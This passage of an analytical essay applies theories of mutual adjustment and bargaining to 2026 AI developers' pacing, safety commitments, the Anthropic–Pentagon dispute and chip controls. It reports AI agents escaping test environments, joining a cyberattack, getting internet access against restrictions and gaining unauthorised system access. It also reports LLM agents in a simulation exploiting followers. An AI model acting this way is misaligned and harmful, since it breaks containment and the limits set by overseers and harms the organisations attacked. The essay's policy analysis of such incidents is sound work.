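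Such a clause has a reasonable defence. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere with few protections, one developer's strict safeguards may prevent little harm and drive away its customers. But B reasoned the same way in the testing game, where it hurried because A already had. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. Mengesha approves of publishing such conditional rules in principle, but calls this one "a relaxation of commitments".

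A conditional policy can also support safety if each developer expects its rivals to stay careful only as long as it does. In *To regulate or not*, conditionally safe developers hold out against unsafe ones over a wider range of disaster risks than unconditionally safe developers do, provided that unsafe work is rarely discovered. If it is usually discovered, unconditional safety does better. The companies' clauses only partly resemble the conditional policy. They permit a developer to respond to a careless rival but do not commit it to doing so, so the rival has little reason to expect any consequence.

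### OpenAI's pauses and the timing of releases

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work, so it is possible to check whether rivals responded. The first pause followed an incident that OpenAI discovered on 20 July. Thousands of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and wrote that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay.

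Anthropic did not follow. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies might now release models on different timetables while both prepared to go public, and that neither was stopping. OpenAI did not hold back for long. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it rated its forthcoming model Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities, the first of its models to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

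The second pause began after another escape on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its later page *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by late October the company was cutting off all internet access during frontier training.

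Neither pause seems to have changed a rival's timetable. That fits the testing game, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who wrote on 30 November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But they had a reason to stress this, since they were arguing for limits that would bind their rivals too.

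The pauses are also weaker evidence of a race than they appear. OpenAI paused because of its own incidents, and a rival that had suffered none on that scale could sincerely believe it had less reason to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower keeps going while the leader pauses even when both are pacing themselves, so a rival's failure to pause does not prove that developers have abandoned restraint. Slowing down can also benefit the developer itself. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. A developer that fears losing staff may gain less from hurrying than the testing game assumes.

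Existing financial commitments create the opposite incentive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments loses a great deal by leaving its machines idle, whatever its rivals do.

### Models held back from release

By November, release dates had become a poor guide to how fast developers were moving. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, that these models have been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some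 employees think the problem can be fixed, others would use future models only internally, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies do not contradict the main point. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

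If the companies are holding models back, they are not always taking the hasty step in the testing game, but the competition may have moved to training, where rivals see less. A developer that adjusts parametrically to its rivals' public models is then responding to outdated information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building a capability and revealing it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, so caution about release can weaken restraint in training. Their version with hidden capabilities also makes the overly optimistic assumption that an AI model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. The July incident involved unreleased models, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

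### Safety practices that spread

Developers also follow one another towards greater caution. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. This similarity suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, because the companies may be responding to the same government requests. For instance, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union.

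The events of autumn 2026 are better evidence, because their order is known. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step. On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four outside organisations examining its models and safeguards. Anthropic also copied OpenAI. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On 22 November OpenAI published a measure of how its models' ability to predict text had improved. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, while warning that the companies' scales are not comparable.

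These cases look more like the shared-standard game. Once one developer has admitted outside evaluators, a second can follow at modest cost and would look evasive if it refused. Delay is different, because a developer that waits while others continue may lose customers and investors. Developers therefore seem to be playing both games at once, and how readily they copy a practice depends largely on what it costs and whether outsiders can see it. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models during training and evaluation would be a harder test of whether rivals copy a practice than outside assessment is. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring would save that money, and other developers would find it hard to tell.

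## Deference and bargaining: vetoes, threats and payments

In the testing game, a developer hurries because it ignores its rival's loss. Under Lindblom's definition of deferential adjustment (1965, p. 45), a deferential developer may not knowingly do its rival more than trivial harm, so it would keep testing slowly.

Some decision-makers defer out of courtesy, but many do so because the other side could stop them anyway. A veto has much the same effect as deference but is more reliable, because the party at risk judges the harm for itself.

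### What vetoes protect and what they prevent

Scharpf and Mohr find that deference has two advantages over parametric adjustment. The parties can't end up in an equilibrium worse than their starting point, because somebody would object first. They also can't move endlessly from one arrangement to another, because one objection is enough to stop a move. A pure system of vetoes permits only Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit someone and harm no one. Deference without a veto gives a weaker guarantee, since X may misjudge what Y cares about. Neither arrangement, with or without a veto, protects people whose interests nobody in the system respects or represents.

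The price is that very little gets through. Scharpf and Mohr estimate how little by assuming that policy options are scattered at random and that each party's preferences are unrelated to everyone else's. A proposal that attracts its sponsor is then as likely to hurt any other party as to help it. With n parties, the chance that all the others accept is

(1/2)^(n−1).

That is 1 in 2 with two parties, 1 in 4 with three, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. Real interests are related, so parties with similar interests will agree more often than this, and parties with directly opposed interests may never agree. A party with no stake in a proposal has no reason to block it, so n should include only the parties the proposal affects. The chance of agreement still tends to fall quickly as more parties with different interests gain a veto.

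Lindblom's reply was the hope that parties who kept blocking one another would start looking for new options that all of them could accept (pp. 47–51). As a rough estimate, the formula implies that five parties would need 16 attempts on average, and ten would need 512, if every new proposal were a fresh random draw. A good negotiator needs fewer, because she learns from each objection what to change. Lindblom's reply is therefore plausible for small groups with time to spare. Scharpf and Mohr answer that the room for new solutions still shrinks rapidly as vetoes become more numerous and more varied.

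Scharpf had seen the problem in the German federal ministries that he and Renate Mayntz studied in the 1970s. Departments usually designed their initiatives so that other departments would not object, because the Cabinet was generally unwilling to act while a dispute between departments remained open. The Cabinet had the authority, in principle, to settle these disputes. Its reluctance to use it made an objection close to a veto, and departments that foresaw an objection had little reason to make the proposal at all. Mayntz and Scharpf warned that such vetoes could block innovative policies and leave the government immobile.

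Vetoes also work badly when circumstances change. Scharpf and Mohr point out that a pure veto system keeps an existing arrangement in place for as long as anyone would lose by changing it, even if outside events have made it worse. Suppose five agencies must all agree to replace a safety test for AI models. New models learn to recognise the test, so it no longer reveals much, but one agency has built its budget around running it. That agency can block its replacement, even though nobody would adopt the test today.

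Much therefore depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. If a developer needs permission to release a model, an objection blocks the release. If it needs no permission, development continues when someone objects to a slowdown. Developers mostly don't need permission for frontier training, so the power to block agreement usually favours faster development.

### Paying for consent

Bargaining can save a proposal that one party would otherwise veto. Suppose a project would bring A a gain of 10 and cost B 6. Without a payment, B will veto it, and they lose the joint gain of 4. But if A pays B 8, each comes out ahead by 2.

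The economist Ronald Coase generalised this idea in 1960. In Scharpf and Mohr's account of the Coase theorem, which Lindblom does not mention, bargainers will carry out every change whose total gains exceed its total losses, and no others. This holds whoever has the legal right to decide, although that right determines who pays whom. If A needs no permission for the project above, B would offer at most 6 to stop it. A would refuse, so the project goes ahead whether or not B has a veto. If A's gain were only 4, the project would fail in both cases. With a veto, B would refuse any payment A would offer. Without one, B would pay A between 4 and 6 to give the project up.

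The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The parties must have complete information, negotiate with negligible effort or expense, and be able to divide the gains, by payments or by trading one issue against another. Everyone affected must also take part. Scharpf and Mohr observe that if negotiation took no effort or expense, harm to outsiders would not be a problem, because the outsiders could join the talks. In reality, two developers can make a bargain that suits both and leaves the public with the risk. The theorem also does not cover whether the division is fair, even though a party that has to pay to avoid harm ends up poorer than one that can demand payment for accepting it.

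Threats weaken the link between consent and benefit. If A pays for B's consent, B's acceptance shows that B expects to be better off than before, but if A threatens B, it shows only that B prefers the deal to the punishment. Suppose A would gain 4 from a project and B would lose 6, and A threatens to inflict a loss of 8 if B objects. B may give in, although the project leaves the two together worse off by 2. B could do slightly better by paying A 5 to drop both the project and the threat, but then others would learn that threatening B is profitable. If B refuses both, A must carry out the threat, which may hurt A too, or others will stop believing its threats.

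Hidden information can prevent a good bargain even between parties who make no threats. In the earlier example, the project is worth 10 to A, but A may not know whether it would cost B 6 or 9. If A offers 9, B always accepts and A gains 1. If A offers 6, A gains 4, but B accepts only if its cost is 6. A does better on average with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of a low cost is above one in four. But if the cost is 9, B refuses, and they lose a deal that would have suited both. B can't solve this by announcing that its cost is 9, because it would make the same announcement if the cost were 6.

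If both developers in the testing game promise to test slowly, but nobody can enforce the promises, A still does better by hurrying even when B keeps its word. The promise changes A's choice only if B would discover the breach soon enough, and respond strongly enough, to leave A worse off for hurrying. A bargain over the pace of AI development therefore depends on a way to check what each side does.

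### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry for such a bargain. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought a slowdown that gained researchers even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time well.

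Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to admit outside evaluators, and it is the only step Anthropic committed itself to. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not offer to slow Anthropic down by a stated amount if its rivals stayed at full speed.

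The rivals replied warmly but committed themselves to little. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that both men endorsed the call the same day. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman's commitment covered only the evaluators, so every company's offer to slow down still depended on what the others did. This is bargaining in Lindblom's sense, but at a very early stage. Nobody can accept a conditional promise until the condition is stated, and the leaders had not settled who must slow down, by how much or from what date.

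Amodei also used other forms of adjustment. He admitted evaluators before anyone else had agreed to, a prior decision to which rivals had to respond. OpenAI quickly promised to match it, which suggests that this worked. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a tactic that fits Lindblom's indirect manipulation. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness to his own influence, but the mechanism is plausible where a few researchers are very hard to replace.

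Developers would also have to decide how to divide the costs of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had been telling investors of a $30 trillion market. An agreement that froze every company's position would suit the leader best. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company that is behind could reasonably ask for time to catch up, or for payment. Bargainers in Coase's world would settle this with money, but real developers might find it hard even to discuss, since Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He presumably means competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

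Any one leading developer could block the agreement by carrying on as before, and the US government could block it by withholding support. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reported, alongside the call for a slowdown, that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. Chinese developers have a kind of veto without taking part, because American companies fear losing their lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others.

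Embedded evaluators are meant to check whether companies keep such an agreement. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. They would look at how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents and broken commitments. By November Anthropic had begun working with them, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Evaluators with this access could probably tell whether a company had run the tests it promised. It would be harder to tell whether two companies had slowed down equally, because they have no common measure of pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that in most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. An evaluator's report can therefore show that someone broke an agreement, but its effect depends on how the other parties respond.

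### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Anthropic was seeking an agreement with its rivals, it was in court over a failed bargain with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

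For three months the two sides negotiated in the ordinary way, exchanging emails and draft contract language. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to threats. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

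Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with the company. In Lindblom's terms, the government had moved from bargaining to authoritative prescription. It gave the orders to agencies and contractors, who could hurt Anthropic by obeying them.

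Anthropic's veto was narrower than Hegseth's remark implied. The company could refuse to supply Claude for two purposes, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model. The Pentagon was also free to buy nothing from Anthropic, as the court accepted. Defenders of the Pentagon think even a narrow veto is too much. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable when the supplier is hard to replace, but it seems a better argument for choosing another supplier than for punishing the first one.

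The case fits the Coase theorem badly because each side treated a principle as indivisible. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but said that giving up the two limits would betray its founding purpose. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms for every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Even so, the two sides may have been close to a deal. Just after the government's actions, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". If that was true, carrying out the threat did both sides considerable harm over a small remaining difference. Anthropic later gave evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.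 The Pentagon had to remove a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

The two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on this contradiction when it ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Courts thus held a further veto, but the federal appeals court in Washington did not use it when Anthropic challenged a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under another statute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that an unpredictable model and a lack of trust in its maker might be enough to justify the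 designation. On 25 September they upheld it over the dissent of Judge Karen Henderson, and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed several earlier panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

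Neither side could have checked the agreement they were fighting over. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon could not look inside the model to confirm that Claude would do what its commanders wanted. The government conceded in the district court that this was equally true of any other "black box" model. Both sides therefore had to rely on trust, and a public ultimatum was a poor way to build that trust.

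### Chips and distillation

The United States and China have hardly begun to bargain over the pace of AI. Instead, the US government restricts China's access to advanced chips, and these restrictions change what Chinese developers can do whether or not they consent. Lindblom would call this unconditional manipulation, as long as the US government does not offer to lift the restrictions in return for something. Amodei supports the restrictions. In January 2026 he argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the United States should not give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during a critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

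Limits on chip exports leave a gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any. Requiring a licence for the chips in such data centres may narrow this gap by giving American officials a veto, which they exercise through the companies that own the machines. The veto's effectiveness depends on how well those companies know who is really renting from them.

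Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is much harder to block. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation resembles parametric adjustment, because a Chinese developer that distils an American model takes the model as it finds it and ignores the effect on the company that built it. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. American companies can close the accounts they suspect, but they can't shut out distillation completely while they sell the same answers to everyone else.

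These measures affect the chances of an agreement to slow down in two opposite ways. If chip controls keep China further behind, American developers can slow down without losing their lead, which is why Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. But a government whose companies are already behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep them there. The United States could offer to relax some of the controls in return for verified restraint. China would need to believe the offer, and the United States would need to see enough of China's AI training to know that the restraint was real.

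So far the United States and China have agreed on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei credits the White House with setting up. A hotline can help when each side wants the other to know about an accident, but a lack of reports doesn't prove that there have been no accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a more demanding precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Counting missiles would be easier for inspectors than establishing what a data centre had been training, or whose model had supplied the answers it trained on.

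## Do the forms raise general welfare? A simulation test

Parametric adjustment, vetoes and bargaining each have weaknesses, but officials and companies usually mix them. Lindblom wrote about the benefits of mutual adjustment as a whole, which suggested to Scharpf and Mohr that the forms might do more good together than separately. In 1994 they tested the idea with a computer simulation.

### A world where every choice affects everyone

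Each simulated player chooses among a few policy options, such as cutting a budget, raising taxes or borrowing. Each combination of the players' choices is an outcome, and the program gives every player a random payoff between 0 and 100 for each outcome. Eight players with three options each face 3⁸, or 6,561, outcomes, and when one player switches options, the payoffs of all eight change. Scharpf and Mohr call this a "horror world". They chose it because a method that works when everything is connected should work more easily when only some decisions affect each other.

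The players are short-sighted and pick whichever option would be best for them if nobody moved again. The player who can gain most from switching options goes first, then the player who can gain most after that switch, and so on. Under parametric adjustment, play stops at a Nash equilibrium. If play cycles instead, the program assigns the players their starting payoffs.

Scharpf and Mohr measure welfare by adding up every player's payoffs and rescaling the total so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This treats a point as worth the same to every player, as if payoffs were money. An outcome picked at random would score about 0.5 on average, which provides a benchmark for the results.

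### One game played three ways

Scharpf and Mohr's example has four players, A to D, with two options each. Play starts in cell 1 of the sixteen possible outcomes. These are the cells that matter most:

| Cell | Who has switched | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 20 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 153 |
| 2 | A | 97 | 29 | 52 | 0 | 178 |
| 4 | A and B | 73 | 76 | 99 | 38 | 286 |
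| 5 | C | 48 | 23 | 79 | 98 | 248 |
| 6 | A and C | 42 | 60 | 60 | 31 | 193 |
| 9 | D | 94 | 8 | 5 | 37 | 144 |
| 10 | A and D | 24 | 71 | 31 | 34 | 160 |

Under parametric adjustment, A has the most to gain and moves the group to cell 2, which raises A's payoff by 77. B, who lost 40 from that move, then gains 47 by switching too. This takes the group to cell 4, where nobody can do better by switching alone. Cell 4 also happens to have the highest total payoff of all sixteen outcomes. Scharpf and Mohr warn that such a good outcome is not typical.

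With vetoes, B and D block A's move to cell 2 because both would lose from it. C would like to move to cell 5 and D to cell 9, but B would lose heavily from either move. The group therefore stays in cell 1, with a welfare score of 0.20. All four players would be better off in cell 4, but reaching it takes two switches, and the first would leave at least one player worse off.

Bargaining overcomes this obstacle. A moves to cell 2 and pays B 40 and D 18 to cover their losses, which leaves A with 39, 19 more than at the start. D would next like to move to cell 10, but would gain only 16 and have to pay A and C 36. C would gain 8 in cell 6, one point too few to compensate B. Finally, B moves to cell 4 for a gain of 7, and nobody objects because everyone else gains too.

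C's failed move shows a limit on bargaining in the simulation. The move to cell 6 would have raised the total by 15, because A and D would have gained as well. But only the player who proposes a move pays compensation. Under the ideal conditions of the Coase theorem, A and D would have helped C pay, and the move would have gone ahead.

### How the forms did on their own

In Scharpf and Mohr's simulations of random games with two options per player, parametric adjustment reached an equilibrium in 90 of 100 games with two players, 34 of 100 with five and 6 of 100 with twelve. Adding options also made equilibrium less common. Games with six players reached one in 24 of 100 cases when each player had two options, and in 4 of 100 when each had five. In another 60 games with three players and three options, adjustment reached an equilibrium in 28. Welfare was higher than at the start in 23 of these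 and lower in five.

Later mathematical work suggests that the order of play causes much of the steep fall. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies players who take turns switching to whatever is best for them at that moment. If they move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they settle shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. If the next player is chosen at random, and there are many players with two options each, they settle in about 63% of games, which is nearly every game that has an equilibrium in pure strategies. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) proves a closely related result for games in which ties between payoffs are possible but rare.

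Under Scharpf and Mohr's rule, the player with the most to gain always moves next. As with a fixed rotation, the same position always leads to the same next move, so players who enter a loop never leave it. A random order lets them escape, but players in Heinrich and colleagues' simulations took longer to settle when the order was more random.

Scharpf and Mohr also worried that a bad starting point might put an equilibrium out of reach. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) summarises a reassuring result. In almost all random games that have an equilibrium and more players than options per player, some sequence of moves leads to it from any other position.

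The equilibria themselves are fairly good in such games. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) gives formulas for the average payoff when many players have two options each. If payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a random outcome gives the average player 50 points, an equilibrium about 67 and the best outcome about 81.5. The equilibrium average is about 67 because each player has the better of two random payoffs, given what the others are doing, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 100 averages 67. On Scharpf and Mohr's scale, this equilibrium would score about 0.76.

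These results depend on the payoffs being random. With random payoffs, a player who switches for a gain is as likely to help any other player as to hurt them, so the side effects cancel out on average. But in the testing game between two developers, one developer's gain from hurrying always comes with a loss to the other. Random games therefore make parametric adjustment look better than it would be in the kind of situation that worries people about AI.

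*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, where conflict is built in. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the testing game. Without added mechanisms, the models consistently refused to cooperate. Cooperation rose most when the agents could sign contracts for payments that depended on what each did, or delegate their choices to a mediator that acted according to who else had delegated. Repeated play also helped, but much less when agents kept meeting new partners. The contracts resemble Scharpf and Mohr's bargaining, but the experiment enforced them automatically, which is a large advantage over agreements between real developers.

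Vetoes and bargaining did worse in the simulation as the number of players rose. The table shows the average gain in the welfare score over thirty games. Each player had two options, and games started from either the worst outcome or a random one.

| Players | Vetoes, worst start | Vetoes, random start | Bargaining, worst start | Bargaining, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
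| 8 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When everyone is badly off, a change hurts few players, so vetoes do little harm. From an average starting position, almost any change hurts someone, and with eight players, vetoes prevent nearly all improvement.

The collapse between eight and twelve players is hard to explain when games start from the worst outcome. In the worst of the 4,096 outcomes of a twelve-player game, the average player has only about 22 points, so most would welcome a change. By a rough calculation, the losers from a switch would lose about 50 points in all, and the player with the most to gain would usually gain enough to compensate them. The random-start figures are more convincing evidence that both methods become less effective in large groups.

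### Small coalitions that need outsiders' consent

Scharpf and Mohr then let some of the players form a coalition, which chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff for its members. A coalition can combine several switches into one move. In the four-player example, A and B together could go straight from cell 1 to cell 4, and nobody would veto it.

A coalition's effect on outsiders depends on the rules it faces. If it can dictate the outcome, it may benefit its members while harming outsiders. In some games, adding a member to a dictatorial coalition reduced general welfare, although larger coalitions did better on average. If outsiders can respond freely but not object, their countermoves undo much of what the coalition achieves. This combination of internal cooperation and external parametric adjustment produced only modest gains unless the coalition was large.

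Requiring outsiders' consent worked better. When eight players had three options each and outsiders could veto changes, a coalition of two or three was enough to reach a middling score from the worst start. From a random start, it took five or six members to make a noticeable difference. When the coalition could also pay outsiders for their consent, two or three members reached two thirds to three quarters of the maximum from either start.

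These are Scharpf and Mohr's most important results, because they give some support to Lindblom's hope for mutual adjustment. But they look less impressive given that a random outcome would score 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a central official who examined just ten random outcomes and imposed the best would also score about 0.7. She would have to know eighty individual payoffs accurately, and her choice could leave some players much worse off than before. The simulation can't show whether mutual adjustment beats central coordination, because Scharpf and Mohr compared it only with the starting position and with a perfect optimum.

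Scharpf and Mohr also assumed that coalitions recruit the players whose interests fit best with those of existing members. In the example, A's best partner by this rule is D, but B and C would veto the pair's favourite move, which is to cell 9. A would do better to recruit B, the player most hurt by A's first move. They report that recruiting opponents would have made coalitions more effective when outsiders had vetoes. This suggests that a safety alliance of AI developers might achieve more by including a sceptical rival than another company that already agrees.

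### The cost of finding and sharing a good outcome

Reaching the best possible outcome requires a grand coalition of all players, which would have to examine every outcome. Eight players with three options each would need to look up more than 52,000 payoffs. By Scharpf and Mohr's formula, a single leader and the other seven players must look up 98 payoffs to find the best pair. Adding a third member takes another 372, and a fourth another 1,210. Small coalitions therefore save most of the effort. If a coalition keeps growing one member at a time, however, it eventually requires more lookups than forming a grand coalition at once.

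Members must also agree pair by pair on how to share their gains, so a coalition of three has 3 relationships to settle and a coalition of eight has 28. In one example, three players who began with 2 points each find an outcome that gives them 3, 11 and 0. The third player would rather leave than lose 2 points, so the second makes up the loss. Players then repeatedly demand one point from better-off partners. Each round goes to the player who would lose less from a breakdown, relative to the point at stake. They finish with 4, 5 and 5.

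Payments to outsiders reduced the effort of searching, because a coalition could buy off an objection instead of looking for its next-best move. They also increased the effort of sharing, because there was more to share. Scharpf and Mohr could not add the two kinds of effort together, so they could not say which combination required the least overall. They also concede that they underestimated the effort of bargaining, because the simulated outsiders report their losses truthfully and accept the minimum compensation. A real company with a veto would probably exaggerate its loss and hold out for more.

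### Leaders whose followers can only leave

The successful coalitions in the simulation followed a rule that nobody may harm an outsider without consent. A study of AI agents gives some idea of what happens when people can leave a bad leader but can't block the leader's decisions. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) had 30 agents powered by the language model GPT-6 Luna decide whether to act alone or join a group run by one of them.

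An agent on its own pays a fee of 1 in every round. A group of m members shares a single fee, so each pays 1/m, but everyone except the leader also pays 0.6 for giving up control. Joining is therefore worthwhile only in a group of at least three. The leader can take 0.4 per round from any follower for the rest of a five-round period, after which the follower must leave. The leader's share of the fee then rises by

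1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/(m(m − 1)).

This loss shrinks quickly as the group grows. After each round the game has a 99% chance of continuing, so exploiting one follower for a full period gives the leader an expected gain of about 1.96 points. If the follower then leaves and nobody replaces them, the expected loss from higher fees is about 2.26 points in a group of seven, but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of departure should keep leaders honest in groups of up to seven. For thirty agents to all belong to a worthwhile group with an honest leader, they would need between five and ten groups, which makes some form of polycentric governance necessary.

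Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of simulations, each lasting twenty periods. In one of each pair, all the agents began under a single leader, and in the other they began independently. A period counted as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Of the 200 periods, 117 were polycentric, with similar numbers for the two kinds of start. But the groups did not last. They grew, sometimes to as many as 14 members, until exploitation drove followers out and new groups formed.

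Having several groups of a suitable size did not guarantee that followers were treated well either. After the first period, leaders were exploiting followers 53% of the time in the simulations that began under one leader, and 42% of the time in the others. Leaders took 92% of the gains from shared fees when the agents began independently. They took 104% when the agents began under a single leader, so followers as a group would have been better off alone. The theory had assumed that nobody would replace a departing follower, but in the simulations leaders could recruit replacements, which weakens a follower's threat to leave, and some leaders explicitly counted on doing so.

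The choice of model also mattered. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, 1,988 of the situations in which Luna had decided whether to exploit followers. Sol began new exploitation in 42% of them and Luna in 32%. Where only Sol did so, Luna's explanations mostly stressed that departures would raise fees, while Sol's mostly stressed that new members would replace those who left. Sol never ran a society, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Even so, the same rules can evidently produce different conduct depending on which model leads.

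In Scharpf and Mohr's study, outsiders could stop a harmful move or demand payment before it happened, and small coalitions raised everyone's welfare together. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study, followers could react only afterwards, and the leaders kept most of the benefit. The games differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Scharpf and Mohr's view that consent is essential.

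### Do the conditions hold for AI?

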